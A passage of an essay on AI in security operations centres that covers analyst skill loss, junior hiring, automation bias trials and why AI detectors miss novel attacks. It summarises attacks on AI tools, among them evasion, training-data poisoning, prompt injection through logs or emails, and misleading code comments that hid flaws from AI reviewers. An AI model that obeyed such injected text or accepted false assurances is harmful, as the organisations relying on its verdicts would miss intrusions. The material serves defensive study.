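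Students in the AI group were more likely to cheat on the first test, which the researchers estimate explains at most about a third of the immediate gain. More importantly, both groups took about 33 minutes on the task, and students with AI spent less time writing and used some of the saved time to read and search. Outside a laboratory, many people use AI to finish sooner. A security operations centre that buys an AI tool to clear its queue faster is unlikely to let junior analysts spend the saved hours reading.

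What people were learning probably partly explains the difference between these gains and the losses in the other experiments. Students can learn about gene editing by reading a good explanation, but learning fractions takes practice, which they don't get from reading the answer to a problem. The essay results in Contractor and Reyes's experiment fit this account. Students who had AI write for them produced much better essays at first, but when they wrote alone a week later, they did no better than the control group. Students who mainly had it explain things kept more of their gains, although the differences are imprecisely estimated and the students chose how to use it.

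An analyst needs to learn both concepts and judgement. AI can explain what an encrypted tunnel is, probably better than a busy colleague would. But judging whether a particular tunnel on a particular laptop is suspicious takes practice on many alerts, and analysts get less of that practice when an AI supplies the verdict.

### What happens to beginners at work

Few studies follow people for months as they learn a job with AI. The best known, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work*, covers 5,172 customer support agents whose company introduced an AI tool that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the less experienced and less skilled ones improved in both speed and quality. The agents also seem to have learned from the tool, since they were still more productive when software failures stopped the suggestions than they had been before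 it was introduced.

This evidence about unaided performance in a real job favours AI. A support agent who reads a good reply hundreds of times and sees how customers react has plenty of opportunity to learn it, but a security analyst who accepts a wrong benign verdict usually gets no feedback. The support agents also faced mostly familiar problems, whereas the concern in security is novel attacks.

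People who get better results with an AI tool have not necessarily learned the skill. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with customer service staff at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, in which the agents with the lowest ratings gained most from AI. The agents had the AI throughout, and the researchers leave the question of whether they learned or lost skills to future work.

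### How junior analysts learn

New analysts have traditionally learned by investigating the same fraudulent email dozens of times and writing the same case notes until they know what normal activity looks like (Zorz, 2026, *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder*). AI tools now do much of this work. Zorz reports that Swimlane, which sells automation for security operations, surveyed 500 security staff and managers at British and American organisations that already use AI.

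About a quarter of them (24%) said that AI had limited their ability to build skills, according to *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026). Of that group, 91% found their work more satisfying because of AI, compared with 92% of those who said it had helped them learn. A manager who asks junior staff only whether they are happy with the tool will therefore not find out whether they are learning.

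The survey recorded respondents' opinions but didn't test their skill. Some who felt held back may have learned a great deal, and some who felt fine may have learned less without noticing, like the Turkish students. Although 92% said they could spot an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation, respondents' most common worry about using more AI was that analysts would rely on it too heavily. Swimlane sells automation, so it has a commercial interest in the results, but this makes the complaints about lost learning more credible because the company has little reason to exaggerate them.

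The same survey also gives reasons for optimism. Of the respondents, 35% said AI had given them more time to investigate complex threats, and 43% said they spent less time on repetitive work and more on broader responsibilities. Muncaster also cites a 2025 survey by Abnormal AI, another security vendor, in which 73% of analysts said manual or reactive tasks were stalling their careers, and 44% of centres were planning to move their most junior analysts into more senior roles.

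Junior analysts may well learn faster this way. The hundredth copy of a fraudulent email teaches them very little, and an afternoon tracing a real intrusion with an AI that answers questions could teach them more than a month of routine alerts. But the surveys show only that people have time for harder work, or expect to. They don't show whether juniors can do that work without the AI, or how many routine cases they must see before they can understand harder ones. An analyst who has never learned what a payroll clerk's laptop normally does may struggle to recognise a subtle intrusion on it.

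### Fewer first jobs

People can also fail to acquire a skill because nobody hires them for a job where they would learn it. In the Swimlane survey, 47% of respondents expected AI to make it harder to enter the profession. Most of them expected employers to demand more of applicants, and the rest (10% of all respondents) expected fewer chances for juniors to gain experience.

Job advertisements are better evidence than expectations because they record what employers did. The AI Workforce Consortium, a group led by Cisco, examined cybersecurity advertisements in the G7 countries. According to SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026), senior-titled roles grew by 65% and junior ones by 5.9%, so the number of junior roles for each senior one fell by about 36%. The share of advertisements that asked for AI skills doubled in a year, from 14.2% to 28.5%.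 In a related survey by Cisco, which sells security products, employers said that hands-on experience with AI agents and technical depth in security were the hardest things to find in junior candidates. Candidates would normally get much of that depth in a first job.

These figures don't show that AI caused the difference. Employers may want experienced people because attacks have become more frequent, and a job advertisement doesn't show whether anyone was hired.

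Evidence on job cuts is mixed. Barracuda, also a security vendor, surveyed 2,000 IT and security decision-makers in 16 countries. Among the 200 Australians, 45% said their firms had replaced entry-level security staff with AI, and 33% reported cuts to senior roles, according to Information Age's *AI is killing off entry-level cybersecurity jobs* (2026). Worldwide, however, the cuts affected entry-level and executive jobs about equally, according to *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike* (Pogorelec, 2026). The survey counts firms that made cuts, not people who lost their jobs, so a company that replaced one junior analyst counts as much as one that replaced fifty.

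Juniors who do find work may have fewer cases to learn from. Information Age also reports that Arctic Wolf, which monitors other firms' networks, claims its AI agents resolve 60% of customers' security investigations without human help. People and AI share another 38%, which leaves 2% that people handle alone. How much a junior analyst learns there depends mostly on what people do in the shared cases.

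A shortage of experts could take years to appear. Suppose a centre has ten senior analysts, two of whom leave each year, and a junior needs four years of training to replace one. If the centre stops taking on juniors, those already in training will fill the vacancies for four years, and the number of senior analysts will start to fall in the fifth. Even if the centre resumes training at the start of that fifth year, only two senior analysts will be left when the first new ones are ready.

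A real centre would hire experienced people from elsewhere long before that. This works as long as other organisations keep training them, but it gives each organisation a reason to leave the training to others. If most of them do so, they will all compete for the same few experts. AI could also shorten the four years, as its supporters expect, or take over enough of the senior work that a centre needs fewer than ten. The second possibility depends on how well the AI handles attacks unlike those it has seen.

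## Why AI defences fail against new attacks

An organisation could manage with fewer skilled analysts if its AI recognised every attack. How many it recognises depends partly on how new the attacks are, and people use "new" to mean very different things.

An attack is novel to an AI tool if the tool's makers gave it neither an example of the method nor a rule for it, even if specialists described the method years ago. The tool may still catch the attack if it resembles one the makers did cover.

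### Degrees of novelty

| Degree of novelty | Example | What the tool has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| A known method at greater speed | An attacker tries stolen passwords on 10,000 accounts in an hour instead of a month | Rules and examples for the method, but little time to respond |
| Known methods in a new combination | An intruder logs in to a payroll clerk's laptop with a stolen password, then opens an encrypted tunnel to a reputable cloud provider | Examples of each step, but none of the sequence |
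| A method no defender has seen | Someone breaks the mathematics behind a widely used form of encryption | Nothing about the method, though perhaps something about what the intruder does next |

Attacks that use newly discovered software flaws can be only partly new. The programming mistake behind the flaw is often of a familiar kind, and an intruder who gets in through it may then behave in familiar ways. AI is making such flaws much easier to find. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious ones.

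Older defensive tools struggle with new attacks because they compare events with rules and with signatures, which are recorded traces of known attacks. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* how such tools missed attacks that used previously unknown flaws. They also describe how tools that automate the response follow fixed steps that often don't suit a new pattern, and they conclude that novel threats still need human oversight. A tool that learns from data has no fixed list of signatures, but it has a similar weakness.

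### Confident and wrong

Such a tool estimates how likely an alert is to be malicious from how often similar alerts were malicious in the past. In simplified form, the calculation is:

odds of an attack = (share of attacks that look like this ÷ share of harmless alerts that look like this) × overall odds of an attack

The overall odds that an alert is a true attack are usually tiny. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* cites measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks, or odds of 1 to 9,999. If tunnels to a reputable cloud provider appeared in 2% of harmless alerts and 1% of past attacks, the odds that an alert with such a tunnel is an attack would be 0.5 × 1/9,999, and the tool would report that the alert is 99.995% likely to be harmless.

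Now suppose attackers change their habits, and half of all attacks use such a tunnel. The true chance of an attack rises to about 0.25%, fifty times the tool's estimate. Because the tool's confidence measures how well an alert fits past data, it will keep giving the old figure until someone supplies examples of the new attacks.

Most centres would still not investigate an alert with a 0.25% chance of being an attack. The deciding detail is whose laptop it is. If tunnels from payroll laptops made up 0.001% of harmless alerts but 1% of current attacks, the chance of an attack would be about 9%. A tool could use that detail too, but only if its data included people's jobs and its makers had reason to think jobs mattered.

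Another approach is to have the tool learn what normal activity looks like and flag whatever departs from it. This can catch an attack method nobody has seen before. But people often do unusual, harmless things, and Mohsin and colleagues note that early tools of this type could not separate those from real threats. An intruder can also imitate normal activity.

Tools built on large language models may do better, since they can reason about why a payroll clerk would need a tunnel even if no past attack involved one. There is little evidence either way. The survey of alert screening covers 87 core studies, only a few from working centres, and finds persistent gaps in how researchers test tools against deliberate deception and in unfamiliar environments. For tools that filter alerts, it recommends training on older data and testing on newer data. If researchers mix the two at random, the tool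 may train on the same wave of attacks that later appears in its test, and its score will be a poor guide to how well it will handle next year's attacks.

### Attacks on the tool itself

An attacker who knows that an AI will judge the evidence can target the AI itself. The simplest way is evasion, which means making an attack's visible features resemble those of harmless activity. An attacker who can obtain a copy of the tool can test attacks privately until one gets through, and the defenders see only the final attempt.

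Another way is to corrupt the tool's training data so that it classifies some malicious activity as normal. The attacker then needs some influence over the data and has to act long before the intrusion. Over-reliance could have a similar effect without any attacker, because many centres use analysts' verdicts to train or tune the tool later. If the analyst in the payroll case closes the alert because the AI classified it as harmless, the closed ticket may later be used as a confirmed example of harmless activity and reinforce the AI's mistake.

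Language models are also open to prompt injection, because they receive both instructions and evidence as text. A model may follow an instruction in an email or log that it was only supposed to examine. A false reassurance alone can mislead it. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) describes research in which tailored descriptions attached to code hid 32 of 33 real flaws from AI reviewers, although crude attempts could backfire by arousing suspicion. It also cites a test on 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on the strongest models, so the danger varies a good deal with the model and the attacker's effort.

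### How a weak player beat superhuman Go programs

The clearest demonstration of AI brittleness comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them completely. Go programs have been far better than any human for years.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest Go program available to the public. The adversary learned by playing many games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It then won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo set to play at a level well above the best human players.

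The adversary is bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before it lost the ring. Giving KataGo more time to search helped only somewhat. With ten million steps of search per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

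One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. The attack takes some skill to carry out but little to defend against, and someone who understands it can easily explain the defence to a novice.

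Go players had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the flaw before. It went unnoticed through years of excellent results because ordinary opponents never produced the positions that trigger it. A security tool with an excellent record against ordinary attackers could have a similar undiscovered flaw.

The comparison with Go has limits. A human Go player sees the whole board and can spot the threatened ring at a glance, whereas an intrusion may leave only faint traces in the logs. An intruder also has far more freedom than a Go player, who has at most a few hundred possible moves at a time. On the other hand, attackers can't rehearse thousands of times against a tool they can't obtain.

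### What hardening achieved

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, an adversary looked for a winning attack and KataGo then trained against it, for nine rounds. The other used a new program built on a vision transformer instead of the usual type of neural network, in case the flaw came from that design.

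| Defence | Games won by earlier attacks | Games won by a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions added to training | 0% | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | A few per cent | 42% |
| Different type of network | 2.5% | 78% |

The last column shows results with the defending program at a very high setting, 65,536 steps of search per move. All three new attacks were variations on the ring. Tseng and colleagues found that the attacks differed only subtly to a human eye and were no harder for a person to defend against, but the programs had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. In the online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, an article about this research, KataGo's developer explained that there are an enormous number of variations, so which one an adversary finds is fairly arbitrary.

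Training against one variation also left a hardened KataGo vulnerable to a quite different attack. Another adversary beat it in 91% of games at a lower setting by getting it to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rules then stopped it from taking one back.

The defences did reliably stop attacks that the programs had trained against, and they made new attacks less effective or increased the computing power needed to find them. One adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the program from the arms race, won 81% of games when that program searched a moderate amount, but only 4% when it searched eight times as much. During the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. A defender who hears of an attack early can therefore train a program to resist it with fairly little computing power,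 but the program remains exposed until then.

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, and a later program may have closed the gap. Tseng and colleagues thought two approaches might work: training on a much larger collection of attacks, and using a defence that keeps learning while an attacker is probing it.

### One model, many organisations

The ring attack also worked on programs it had not been designed for. Without further training, Wang and colleagues' adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, so it should not win any games at this level. People have beaten several more programs by using the same attack themselves. Changing the type of network did not remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect it comes from the way all these programs learn,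 which is by playing against themselves. An organisation that buys tools from two vendors may similarly get less variety than it expects.

The problem is greater when many organisations use the same model. Suppose 100 organisations each have a 10% chance of missing a certain attack. If each relies on its own analysts, and their mistakes are unrelated, about ten will miss it and the other 90 can warn them. If all of them rely on one AI, the average number that miss it is still ten, but there is a 10% chance that all 100 miss it and nobody raises the alarm.

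An attacker who can rehearse on a private copy of the AI can expect more victims. They could try ten different attacks, each with a 10% chance of getting past it. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and that attack would then work on all 100 targets, so the expected number of victims rises from 10 to 65. An attacker can't rehearse privately against 100 separate teams of people.

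Real teams are less independent than this example assumes. Analysts take the same courses and read the same guidance, and those who defer to the same AI will also share its errors. A common tool does have an advantage, because its maker can fix it for every customer at once. But somebody has to notice the attack first, and organisations that use a different tool or have analysts who investigate for themselves are more likely to do so.

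### A second AI as the checker

If people are slow and out of practice, a second AI could check the first. The benefit depends on how often the two fail together. If each misses 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If the second instead misses 60% of the attacks that the first one missed, 6% get through, so the second AI prevents less than half of the first one's failures.

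Liu and Gao's October 2026 study hints at what might link the errors. They asked language models to look for security flaws in short pieces of code, and gave them notes from a static analyser, a conventional program that examines code without running it. Some notes falsely reported that a safety check was present (a false assurance) or missing (a false alarm). The study covered 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

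The models tended to dispute false alarms after finding the supposedly missing check, but they often accepted false assurances. Compared with true notes about the same code, false assurances reduced detection of real flaws by 11 percentage points for one DeepSeek model, and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven further models. Some of the other three flagged nearly everything as dangerous anyway, so false assurances had less room to reduce their detection.

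An AI's wrong verdict of "benign" is also a false assurance. A second AI that receives this verdict along with the evidence may therefore do worst on the cases the centre bought it to catch, much like the people in the automation bias experiments. The test is only indirect evidence of this, because the notes came from a conventional analyser and the models might treat another AI's opinion with more or less suspicion.

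Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. The best instruction, to treat assurances as claims that needed checking, looked promising at first but failed on new code. Having the model check each note against the code in a separate step, and then showing it which notes had turned out false, worked better. When the assurances were false, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points on 300 new pairs of code samples. A second model improved by about half as much, a gain that could have been due to chance.

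A second AI is therefore more useful if it examines the original evidence before it sees the first verdict. Even then, the two AIs may have learned from similar data, and instructions hidden in a log can reach both. Checking also worked in this study because the code showed whether the note was true. The records behind an alert may be incomplete, in which case rereading them will not show whether the verdict is correct.

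### How often attacks are novel

These failures matter less if attackers rarely do anything new. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The AI tools work faster, search more thoroughly, cost little and don't get tired. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. The agency said that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

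Other evidence fits this account. During security tests in the summer, AI models from four leading companies reached real systems. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

The NCSC's finding is a serious objection to using the AI security argument to guide spending. An organisation with old, unrepaired flaws will probably prevent more damage by repairing them than by preparing its analysts for a method nobody has seen. The speed of some attacks also favours automation, because even a well-practised analyst who needs half an hour to understand an alert may be too late to limit the damage from an attack that finishes in five minutes.

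But the objection doesn't affect the argument's logic, because the argument is about what happens when a novel attack does occur. The NCSC can count only the attacks that somebody noticed, and an attack that defeats every tool is the least likely to be noticed. A tool can also fail to recognise an attack on a familiar weakness if it combines known steps in a new way. And a count of attacks doesn't measure how much damage the common and rare ones each cause.

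The number of new attack methods may also be growing. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. Two days earlier, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had confirmed that a discovery the US had shared with the agency in a briefing was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026).

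The announcement is good evidence that methods unknown to defenders exist and that AI can help find them. It reports no attack, and the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. They have withheld their methods, and the newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers do not have the same weaknesses. AI also gave defenders time to replace the vulnerable systems before anyone was known to be exploiting them.

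Deciphering intercepted messages is a poor example of an attack that skilled analysts would have stopped, because it may leave nothing in an organisation's logs for them to notice. The remedy is to replace the encryption algorithms, which Anthropic and OpenAI plan to do in their own systems by the middle of 2027. Analysts' skill would matter if an intruder used a weakness in the algorithms to get into a network and then had to move around inside it, because actions such as opening a tunnel from a payroll laptop would still look odd.

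## Whether people catch what the AI misses

An attack that gets past the AI can still fail if a person notices it. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested how often professional analysts notice such attacks. The trial used an AI agent that sorts suspicious emails reported by a company's employees. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. Most reported emails are harmless, but some are phishing, which tricks people into giving up a password or opening something dangerous.

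### A trial with planted errors

In the trial, 167 analysts from outside Microsoft each had 25 emails to label as malicious or not malicious. For each email, they could examine a screenshot, the code, the links and the attachments. Their pay depended on speed and accuracy, and recognising a malicious email earned four times as many points as recognising a harmless one.

Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. A control group of 52 worked through the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email and a short explanation, with the emails it had flagged at the front of the queue. The remaining 59 had the same order but didn't know an AI had arranged it, so Bono could separate the benefit of the order from the benefit of the verdicts.

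The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, which left no errors to test people with, so Bono planted one false negative and one false alarm in each analyst's queue. In one false negative, a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 was labelled not malicious, with an explanation taken from a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that the agent was right about 95% of the time when it cleared an email and 80% of the time when it flagged one. Both figures were accurate for the emails they were about to see.

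| Email | Analysts' error | Saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, wrongly cleared by the agent | Called it harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Malicious, correctly flagged | Called it harmless | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | Called it malicious | 14% | 35% |

Analysts who saw the agent wrongly clear a malicious email were almost three times as likely to miss it as those in the comparison group. Each analyst had only one such email, and about 26 of 56 missed it, compared with about 9 of 52. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but its true size could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 percentage points.

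When the agent wrongly raised an alarm, the analysts who saw its verdict did not do significantly worse than the control group. They also spent 53% more time on malicious emails. Bono concludes that they weren't simply approving the agent's alarms. That may be right, but the test included only one false alarm per analyst, so the results are also compatible with an increase in errors of up to about 25 percentage points.

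The control group caught more of the planted attacks partly because it was more suspicious of everything, including 35% of the ordinary harmless emails. Psychologists separate suspicion from ability with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of malicious emails caught) − z(share of harmless emails called malicious)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, and a d′ of 0 means the analysts were only guessing. For emails the agent had cleared, d′ is about 1.3 for the control group and 1.2 for the analysts who saw the verdicts. That difference is far too small to be reliable with so few planted errors. Seeing the verdict seems to have made analysts less willing to call an email malicious, without much affecting how well they could tell malicious emails from harmless ones.

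Some of that reluctance was reasonable. Of the 20 emails the agent cleared in each queue, 19 were harmless, so calling them all harmless would have earned 19 points, while calling them all malicious would have earned only 4. Without the agent's verdicts, either policy would have earned 20 points over the whole queue. Analysts who believed the stated 95% accuracy had good reason to want stronger evidence before overruling the agent. But when a new kind of attack makes that figure wrong, the same reluctance is clearly over-reliance.

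The trial measured this reliance in a single session of about 50 minutes, so it didn't measure skill atrophy.

### What the agent improved

The overall gains were large. In the real product, the agent closes the emails it judges harmless without showing them to people, which Bono calls "resolve-benign". Analysts in the trial read every email, but Bono could work out how resolve-benign would have performed by combining their decisions on flagged emails with the agent's decisions on the rest.

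On the original sample, where the agent made no mistakes, analysts with the agent would have found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. Their F1 score, which combines the share of attacks they catch with the share of their alarms that are correct, would have risen from 0.53 to 0.93. About 83% of the gain in speed came from not reading emails the agent had cleared. With the planted errors and a higher proportion of malicious email, analysts would still have found 3.1 times as many per minute.

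The trial's figures could support having people read the emails that the agent clears, although Bono argues that people gain little from this because they usually agree with the agent. If the agent caught 80% of attacks, analysts who read only flagged emails would catch about 70% overall. Reading the cleared emails too would raise this to about 81%, because analysts in the trial noticed 54% of the planted false negatives. Reading 20 cleared emails would take them roughly 36 minutes, so whether this is worthwhile depends on how many attacks the agent has let through.

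### What happens when the tool gets worse

A simple formula shows how the analysts' behaviour could matter in a novel attack:

attacks missed = (1 − tool's catch rate) × (1 − human's catch rate on what the tool clears)

Suppose a tool catches 95% of attacks. An independent analyst, who judges the cleared emails as well as the control group did, misses 17% of the remaining 5%, or 0.85% of all attacks. A reliant analyst, who performs like the group that saw the verdicts, misses 46% of that 5%, or 2.3% of all attacks. Now suppose attackers find a new method that cuts the tool's catch rate to 20%.

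| Who checks the emails | Missed if the tool catches 95% | Missed if the tool catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and independent analyst | 0.85% | 13.6% |
| Tool and reliant analyst | 2.3% | 36.8% |
| Analyst with no tool | 17% | 17% |

In ordinary conditions, the tool and the reliant analyst together miss far fewer attacks than a person working alone, but in the novel attack they miss more than twice as many. Reliance therefore leaves the pair vulnerable to novel attacks. The reliant analyst would be better off without the tool if the tool's catch rate fell below about 63%. The independent analyst would never be better off without it, because the tool can only reduce the number of attacks left to find.

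The danger is also hard to see in advance. While the tool catches 95% of attacks, relying on it makes the organisation miss about 1.5 more attacks in every hundred. In the novel attack, that number rises to about 23.

The formula assumes that a person reviews every cleared item. Under Microsoft's arrangement nobody does, so the miss rates would be 5% and 80%. The formula also assumes that people catch novel attacks as often as they caught the phishing emails in the trial. If independent analysts missed half of the novel attacks, they and the tool together would miss 40%. Even ordinary false negatives may be harder to catch than the planted ones, which the agent had actually recognised as malicious. Analysts might also stop trusting a tool after a few failures, but only if somebody discovered them.

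The tool's catch rate depends heavily on its design. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested several ways of having a language model investigate alerts. With the same model, alerts and access to evidence, the share of attacks missed fell from 40.4% to 3.1% when the design made the AI state its conclusion before a separate review and required stronger evidence to close an alert. According to the formula, a reliant analyst using the better design would miss 1.4% of attacks, while an independent analyst using the worse design would miss 6.9%. For familiar attacks, an organisation might therefore gain more from improving the tool than from making its analysts more sceptical.

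### Where skill loss enters the formula

Reliance raised the analysts' miss rate from 17% to 46% when they could see the agent's verdict. Switching the agent off should bring the rate back down, but skill atrophy would raise the 17% they miss unaided. Suppose, for example, that after two years with little practice they would miss 40% of attacks with the agent off. If it were on and caught 20% of attacks, 32% would still get past both the agent and the analysts, up from 13.6%, even if the analysts ignored its verdicts.

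The effect of skill loss depends on whether analysts check the tool's verdicts. An analyst who approves every benign verdict without looking at the evidence will miss whatever the tool misses, however skilled they are, so skill loss makes no difference until the tool is off. For an analyst who studies the evidence, it matters immediately. To measure both skill loss and the failure to check, researchers would have to test the same analysts with the tool on and off, before and after a long period of use.

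No published study appears to have tested whether security analysts catch what an AI misses. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a three-phase puzzle experiment in which people who asked for AI help did worse after the researchers removed it. Their later performance was more closely associated with how much they had kept reasoning independently than with how often they had asked for help. The experiment did not test whether people followed wrong answers, and the paper leaves the effect of varying the AI's accuracy to future work.

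The closest evidence from a detection task concerns fake news. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people who repeatedly discussed news items with an AI became worse at spotting fake ones without it, while their recognition of real ones stayed stable. If they had just become more trusting, they should have recognised more of the real items, so the result suggests they became worse at telling the two apart. Judging news items is very different from detecting an encrypted tunnel on a company network, so the finding may not apply there.

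*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times about their use of AI. Their confidence on difficult tasks fell substantially, both in solving the problem alone and in checking the AI's answer. This is consistent with a loss of skill that affects both, but the survey measured confidence, which can also fall when people become more realistic about their abilities.

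The gap in the evidence matters for regulation. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations to assign oversight of high-risk AI systems to people with the necessary competence and training. Gan and Gan point out that such arrangements assume overseers will keep their ability over time, which skill atrophy would undermine.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

The Microsoft trial compared having an AI agent with having none. Older experiments compared different amounts of automation. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. More automation generally went with better performance while the machine worked, but worse performance when it failed and people had to do the task by hand. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

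Onnasch and her colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated how closely the rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown, which only nine experiments measured. These averages show the direction of the effect, but not how many more mistakes people made.

The harm seemed greatest when automation chose actions as well as analysing information. In experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, though that figure seems to come from only two experiments. An AI verdict on an alert is close to choosing an action, since "benign" in practice means "close the ticket". Most of the 18 experiments used student participants. Poor performance after a breakdown may also reflect lost awareness of the situation as much as lost skill.

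*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a test of how the degree of automation affected licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. With more automation, the crews were more aware of the situation and handled failures no worse. Jamieson and Skraaning have also argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so laboratory results are a poor basis for predicting how people will perform in complex systems.

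Wickens and Onnasch, with two colleagues, defended their work in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They point out that the automation in the simulator never failed. It guided crews through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, and the fault was a valve that didn't close. A working tool could well make such a fault easier to handle. They also object that there may have been too few crews to detect an effect, and that the awareness test measured whether crews knew which readings were important instead of what the readings currently were. The crews' own ratings suggested that they felt less involved with more automation. Even so, Wickens and colleagues accept that whether the lumberjack effect applies to real workplaces is still an open question.

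The broken valve resembles an intrusion that happens while a security tool is working properly. The simulator results give some reason to think analysts would cope well with such an intrusion, but they are little evidence of how analysts would handle one that the tool has labelled harmless. The Microsoft trial tested that situation with professionals, although sorting emails is much simpler than running a reactor.

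Generative AI may also change the effect. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026), a commentary, notes that generative AI can automate everything from gathering information to specifying an action, often for people with no training in supervising automation. Whether the effect persists under those conditions is unknown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, but the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

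### What happens in working security centres

People who run security centres already worry about over-reliance on AI. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews about large language models with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, ranging from analysts to security chiefs. They rated five risks: fabricated output, bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and over-reliance. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could lead to false negatives. One security chief said they had gone from chasing false alarms to missing attacks.

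The interviewees mostly blamed human factors. They thought that inexperienced analysts trust automated suggestions more, that tired or hurried people accept them as a shortcut, and that people feel less responsible for a decision they share with an AI. A few admitted that they themselves didn't always check the output. One manager described how a team might skip a review because the model had been working well, then keep skipping it until the model was making decisions without anyone noticing.

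One engineer interviewed expected language models to miss sophisticated groups that attack with tools nobody has seen before. An analyst expected colleagues to lose their skills, as people have lost the ability to read maps, until a centre could no longer function without AI. Other interviewees observed that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, which is a problem if the tools are meant to help junior staff most.

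These are opinions, and Thurner and colleagues classify the loss of skill as something the interviewees anticipated but had not seen. They also introduced over-reliance as a risk before asking for ratings, which may have made it more prominent. The interviews show that practitioners take the problem seriously, but not how often it causes missed attacks.

Most interviewees wanted language models to lean towards false alarms. This should help them catch more attacks, but one manager's model kept flagging the centre's own nightly backups as possible data theft.

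At the university centre with the AI Companion, the analysts' local knowledge helped them recognise harmless activity when the AI couldn't. They closed 26 alerts as benign after the Companion had called them uncertain. Fifteen of these concerned the same type of encrypted tunnel, which the analysts knew students often set up, according to Banstola and colleagues. But closing 15 such alerts could also make it easier to close the next one without much thought, even if the tunnel came from a payroll clerk's laptop.

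Screenshots made these analysts more willing to trust the Companion's drafts. A screenshot can show that evidence is genuine, but an analyst also needs to know whether it is the right evidence. In the payroll case, a screenshot of the server's clean reputation would be authentic and would still support the wrong verdict.

The way an AI's recommendations are explained may affect how well people judge them. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students judge simulated alerts with four styles of explanation. Participants were right 65% of the time with a confidence score alone, 71% with written reasons and 78% when they could see what would change the AI's recommendation. They did best, at 82%, with a confidence score and optional written reasons. Novices tended to accept fluent reasons too readily.

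Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the results as preliminary. Each person judged only four alerts per explanation style, and Rajhans did not report separately on cases where the AI was wrong. The study therefore doesn't show whether any style helps people catch what the AI misses.

### When human review loses attacks

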